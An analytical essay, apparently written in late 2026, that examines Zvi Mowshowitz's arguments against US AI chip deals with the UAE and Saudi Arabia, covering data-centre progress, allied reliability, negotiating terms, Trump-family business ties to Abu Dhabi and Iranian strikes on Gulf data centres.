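Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* found in November 2026 that many enormous sites were going ahead despite the opposition. The research group Epoch AI had forecast, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, that five American sites would probably pass one gigawatt of total power in 2026. Mowshowitz was right that America could build at this scale, and it did so without the emergency programme he wanted. This does not prove that American companies had enough power for every chip they could buy. If they lacked power for some of those chips, the Gulf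 could still have helped, but only by getting its own data centres running.

### What has the Gulf built?

As of late November 2026, the Abu Dhabi campus was apparently not running any AI chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the campus's capacity at 0 megawatts on 23 November, with the first 200 expected in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. The December date is quite uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old and Epoch inferred the date partly from progress at a similar site elsewhere in the UAE, which was more than a year late. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had given no specific date.

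The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made building harder. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the first gigawatt will probably go ahead with added protection, but the UAE will probably spread the rest around the country. G42 said the work was progressing as planned. Just Security estimates that even a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

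Humain is also far behind its most ambitious targets. In November 2025, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it received at least some advanced ones the next month. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that its latest plan with Nvidia is for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, in phases starting in the last quarter of 2026. The company says it is on schedule to build more than 6 gigawatts.

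A site with nothing running yet is not unusual. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* (2026) showed nothing running in the spring at OpenAI's planned sites in Michigan and Ohio. But the American projects are larger in total, and some are larger individually. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, about two and a half times what Epoch expects from the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The official who thought the world's most powerful training facility might be in the UAE by 2029 will probably be wrong, unless the later phases are built quickly and in one place.

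The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would equal about 253,000 H100s. In July 2026, Epoch estimated that the world's largest sites had about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million, so the first stage would add around 0.6 percent.

Also, few chips have been shipped. Patel and colleagues had forecast that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands for 2026, but Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached it before the July rule. Shipments this small can't have deprived American companies of much compute, and they haven't relieved an American power shortage. G42 has been able to buy chips without a licence since July, so the trade-off could still become large.

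### Why help America race at all?

The most upvoted comment on the first essay objected to its whole approach. Mowshowitz had written that if the government was going to put winning the AI race first, it should at least try to win. The commenter found this bizarre from someone who thinks the race could kill everyone, and compared him to the engineer in an old joke who lies under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners how to fix it. The commenter asked why Mowshowitz would urge his opponents to stop harming their own cause, and suggested that a better-run race would make international cooperation harder.

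Orthonormal's reply that Mowshowitz was arguing from his opponents' premises works for chip controls, which Mowshowitz would want whether or not America raced, but it works less well for electricity. It is unclear why someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence soon would want America to build power plants for AI as fast as possible. Thane Ruthenis, who welcomed some American mistakes, counted the failure to build nuclear power among the best ones because it slows America without speeding anyone else up. Mowshowitz argued that more work on safety and security would help America win as well as make AI less dangerous. But his call for an emergency effort on electricity makes most sense for someone who has already decided to race.

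## Could the Gulf states be relied on, and did the United States get enough in return?

Mowshowitz thought the deals could go wrong even if every chip stayed in place and no Chinese customer used one, because a large data centre gives some power to whoever hosts it. His first condition therefore also required that the United States keep the leverage and be able to count on the UAE and Saudi Arabia as friends, and he doubted both.

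### What a host can do

The Gulf governments' simplest threat is to cut the power, which Mowshowitz pointed out they could do at any time. He asked what would happen if they turned on America or used the threat in a negotiation. In his first essay he predicted that even friendly governments would use their position to extract other concessions from Washington. He did not say which, but arms sales and trade terms would be obvious candidates.

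Patel and colleagues had argued that the deals would tie the Gulf to American technology. Mowshowitz replied that American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi would depend on Abu Dhabi too, just as a bank has a problem when a borrower who owes it enough doesn't pay. He also thought the UAE agreement was almost a deal with a single company, G42, and asked whether American security rules would cover G42's sites in Africa and Europe.

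The UAE and Saudi Arabia might eventually become AI powers themselves. Schneider complained in ChinaTalk that the deals would leave three independent centres of AI hardware, when America could have had only China to deal with. That is a serious drawback for someone who thinks superintelligence will decide the future. Mowshowitz wrote that America was handing "a large amount of influence over the future" to authoritarian governments with very different values.

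But America has leverage too. If the UAE switched off American machines, it would lose the income from them and probably its access to newer chips. American courts and sanctions could also reach the data centres and other assets the UAE has promised to buy in the United States. Just Security mentions speculation that the Gulf states committed to American AI partly to secure Washington's military support after the oil money runs out. If so, threatening American data centres would undermine that aim.

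The size of the threat also depends on how much computing capacity is running in Abu Dhabi. American companies could cope with losing the small first stage of the campus, but losing the finished five-gigawatt site would hurt much more if they had no spare capacity elsewhere. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore fairly weak for 2026, but it gets stronger if the campus grows as planned.

### Cowen's questions

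Tyler Cowen asked who would have final control of the data centres, who could shut them down, and what role American companies would play. He also wondered whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE would need nuclear weapons to guard such valuable sites, and whether they would become the most powerful countries in the Middle East. Mowshowitz agreed that many of these were the right questions once the security problem was solved.

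Even so, Cowen supposed he would make the deals if he were president. He thought that if energy was the scarce resource, new AI powers might emerge anyway, and it would be better for the United States to be their partner. He had very little confidence in anyone's judgement on the matter, including his own. He had liked the idea of working with the UAE for some time. In *Scott Alexander on chips (from the comments)* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he described a recent trip there and said he was impressed by its plans to put serious energy behind AI.

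Signing in May 2025 with these questions open was not reckless, because the chips still needed export licences and Washington could have insisted on good answers before approving any shipments. With the July 2026 exemption, Washington gave up much of that control over approved buyers.

### How reliable are the allies?

In his first essay, Mowshowitz said that the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were not reliable American allies. He thought they had close ties to China and were using oil money to buy influence around the world. When the administration complained that the diffusion rule had downgraded friendly countries to second-tier status, he replied that most of them had always been second-tier. He wrote that there was a reason Saudi Arabia was not in NATO or Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States and four other English-speaking countries.

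Membership of those two groups is a poor test, because Japan and South Korea belong to neither and Mowshowitz himself counted both among America's most trustworthy allies. But other analysts shared his doubts about the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment wrote of countries whose interests "only partially align" with America's, and Lawfare described their ties to the United States as "ambivalent".

Mowshowitz was less sure about the geopolitics than about chips. He called it "not my specialty" and guessed that if he was wrong about something, it would be this. Discussions in the week between the two essays had moved him slightly towards thinking the Gulf states were more strategically important than he had realised, but he did not say he had changed his mind about whether they were reliable. ChinaTalk left the passage expressing these doubts out of its reprint, so he sounds more certain there than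 he was.

The best reply to Mowshowitz may be that the deals could make the Gulf states more reliable. Krishnan said the deals would bring the region closer to the United States, and a commenter on LessWrong suggested that one motive was to keep the Arab states out of China's sphere of influence. On this view, Mowshowitz was demanding reliability before the deals that were meant to produce it.

There is some evidence that the United States can use chips to secure cooperation from the Gulf states. Under Biden, G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology from its operations as part of a partnership with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. In return, the UAE got only a small number of advanced chips, with restrictions. So the threat of withholding chips did change G42's behaviour, but the small number also suggests that America could get a lot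 for very few chips. How much G42 changed is disputed. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm to obscure the connection.

### Could America have got more?

Sacks said the only question anyone needed to ask was whether China wished it had made these deals. He thought that it obviously did and that Trump had made them first. Mowshowitz was not sure what it would mean for China to have made them, since it had no comparable chips to sell. He agreed that China would have liked some kind of deal, because money and friends are always useful.

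Sacks's test also leaves out the price. China might envy the sale even if the United States sold too cheaply.

Schneider thought the United States had sold too cheaply. He complained that the administration was treating an old Huawei promise to Malaysia as a sign of Chinese competition, when it involved only $75 million of chips over two years. At about $30,000 a chip, o3's rough price for an H100, G42's 100,000 chips a year would cost $3 billion a year. As Schneider saw it, the Gulf had nowhere else to go and the United States could have asked for much more. He suggested:

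- an off-switch held by American cloud companies
- three times the market price, with the extra going to the US Treasury or an industrial development fund, and some of it used to triple BIS's budget
- a promise not to invest in Chinese technology companies
- sales only of chips made in American factories, which would force Nvidia to help Intel improve
- help with Gaza

This was more a list of ideas than a negotiating plan, and some have problems. At o3's price, tripling what G42 pays would bring in an extra $6 billion a year, easily enough to expand BIS. But most of the UAE's chips were meant for American companies, which would have had to pay any surcharge on their own share. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so the government would have needed a careful legal workaround. Requiring American-made chips would probably have meant a long wait, because TSMC was making Nvidia's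 best chips in Taiwan.

The off-switch is the most useful idea on the list, and Schneider was confident that the UAE would not have rejected the deal over it. It would stop a hostile host from using chips it had seized, but it could not keep them running if the host cut the power. American companies would therefore still need spare capacity elsewhere.

Mowshowitz allowed that America's negotiating position might have been worse than Schneider believed, or that the United States might have won important concessions it had not announced. The announced terms did include the UAE's promise to build or finance equally large data centres in the United States, and Mowshowitz thought this promise was the part that mattered.

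In 2026, G42 held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. This gives Schneider some support, because it suggests that G42 could accept more American control than the public terms of May 2025 required. But the talks came after a war that may have made the UAE more dependent on the United States.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The largest sum promised to the United States was the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. Mowshowitz treated it as an aspiration at best. That is $140 billion a year, more than three times the UAE's total direct investment there so far. The UAE's wealth funds presumably could not put most of their money into one country. He said America should consider it a win if it got the $200 billion announced in May.

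Mowshowitz noted that the administration also claimed to have brought in $14 trillion of new investment, roughly half of America's annual economic output. Jason Furman, a former top economic adviser to Barack Obama, called this "nuts and baseless". Justin Wolfers, another economist, calculated that the $1.2 trillion Trump claimed from Qatar would take every dollar Qataris earned over the next five years.

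Even if the UAE kept its $1.4 trillion investment pledge in full, the United States would gain much less than that sum, because investors own what they buy and expect a return on it. The UAE also made the pledge before the chip agreement. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, told Trump about it at the White House, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The pledge may have helped the UAE get the chips, but it is hard to say how much of the money depended on them.

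### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

When Mowshowitz asked what America got and set out his four conditions, he assumed that its negotiators were trying in good faith to get the most for the country, but he hinted elsewhere that he had doubts. In the first essay he noted that talk of trusted partners always seemed to lead to the Gulf, and left the reason "as an exercise to the reader". In the second he asked why the administration kept making deals with authoritarian governments, "usually in places where Trump has financial ties".

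As evidence, he quoted a *New York Times* article saying that $2 billion had flowed to Trump companies from the Middle East in a month. The article mentioned a planned presidential aeroplane from Qatar and a "Saudi-backed" investment in Trump's cryptocurrency, but the $2 billion crypto transaction announced that month came from Abu Dhabi.

World Liberty Financial is a crypto company founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. It issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. About two weeks before the chip agreement, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, an Emirati investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

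MGX used $2 billion of World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to buy a share of Binance. World Liberty could invest the dollars backing the tokens and keep the returns. The *Times* investigation, republished on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* page, compares this to a $2 billion bank deposit. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that even a 4 percent return would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. MGX said it had considered several stablecoins and chosen USD1 for business and compliance reasons.

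A more direct payment became public only in early 2026. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and the company confirmed the transaction to *Fortune*, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026). The two men who signed for the Emirati side also held top positions at G42. According to press reports cited by Senate Banking Democrats, at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family.

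The White House denied any connection between the investment and the chips. Its lawyer said Trump was not involved in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and a spokeswoman said his assets were in a trust managed by his children. Trump told reporters "I don't know about it", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). World Liberty called any link to the chip decision "100% false".

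Nobody has shown that the chips were offered in exchange for the money. A *Times* article, reposted in World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*, said this about the MGX transaction before the 49 percent stake became public, and later reports do not show an explicit exchange either. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "corruption, plain and simple", but her Democratic colleagues' report says only that the administration's decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

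The deals have other explanations. Sacks had argued publicly for spreading American technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia wanted the sales. In November 2025, the administration approved as many chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42, though the Saudis were not a party to either World Liberty transaction.

Even without proof of a bribe, there is reason to doubt that America got the best terms it could. The president's family had received a large sum from a firm backed by the chairman of the main Emirati buyer. Sacks, who helped lead the negotiations, had founded an investment firm whose early backers included an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The White House said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal, and he had an ethics waiver. The Decoder reports that some National Security Council officials wanted tighter limits on exports, but that Trump dismissed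 six of the council's staff and Sacks then took a central role. All this makes it harder to assume good faith, and much harder to accept without evidence Mowshowitz's second condition, that these were essentially the best available terms.

### The Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 tested the partnership in a way neither essay had discussed. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The damage disrupted banks, businesses and consumer services across the region.

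Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including sites linked to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia (QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026)). Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners.

Mowshowitz worried about what the host countries might do, but did not mention that their enemies might attack the data centres. His first essay warned about terrorists, but only that they might misuse the computing power. Cowen came closer to raising the risk of attack when he asked how the Gulf states would guard the data centres. A reader of the ChinaTalk reprint came closer still, joking that America was trying to create "another Taiwan we have to protect".

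The attacks do strengthen his conclusion that the chips would be better off in America, though for a reason he did not give. A government that wants to hurt American AI companies can reach Abu Dhabi with cheap drones much more easily than Texas. The UAE's plan to spread later data centres around the country would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also leave more sites to defend and inspect.

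The damage did not end the Gulf's plans. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. Investors and analysts quoted in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected the UAE to stay active in AI, though it might have to find some sites abroad.

The war weakens Mowshowitz's argument about reliability. The UAE supported the United States while Iranian drones were hitting Emirati territory, and the Commerce Department cited that support when it eased the export controls in July. An ally interested only in buying chips might have tried to stay out of the war.

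But the UAE has its own reasons to oppose Iran, a dangerous neighbour. China is a major customer and has not attacked the UAE. A dispute in which Washington wanted the UAE to give up something valuable in China would better test the friendship Mowshowitz was asking about, and the war did not involve such a dispute.
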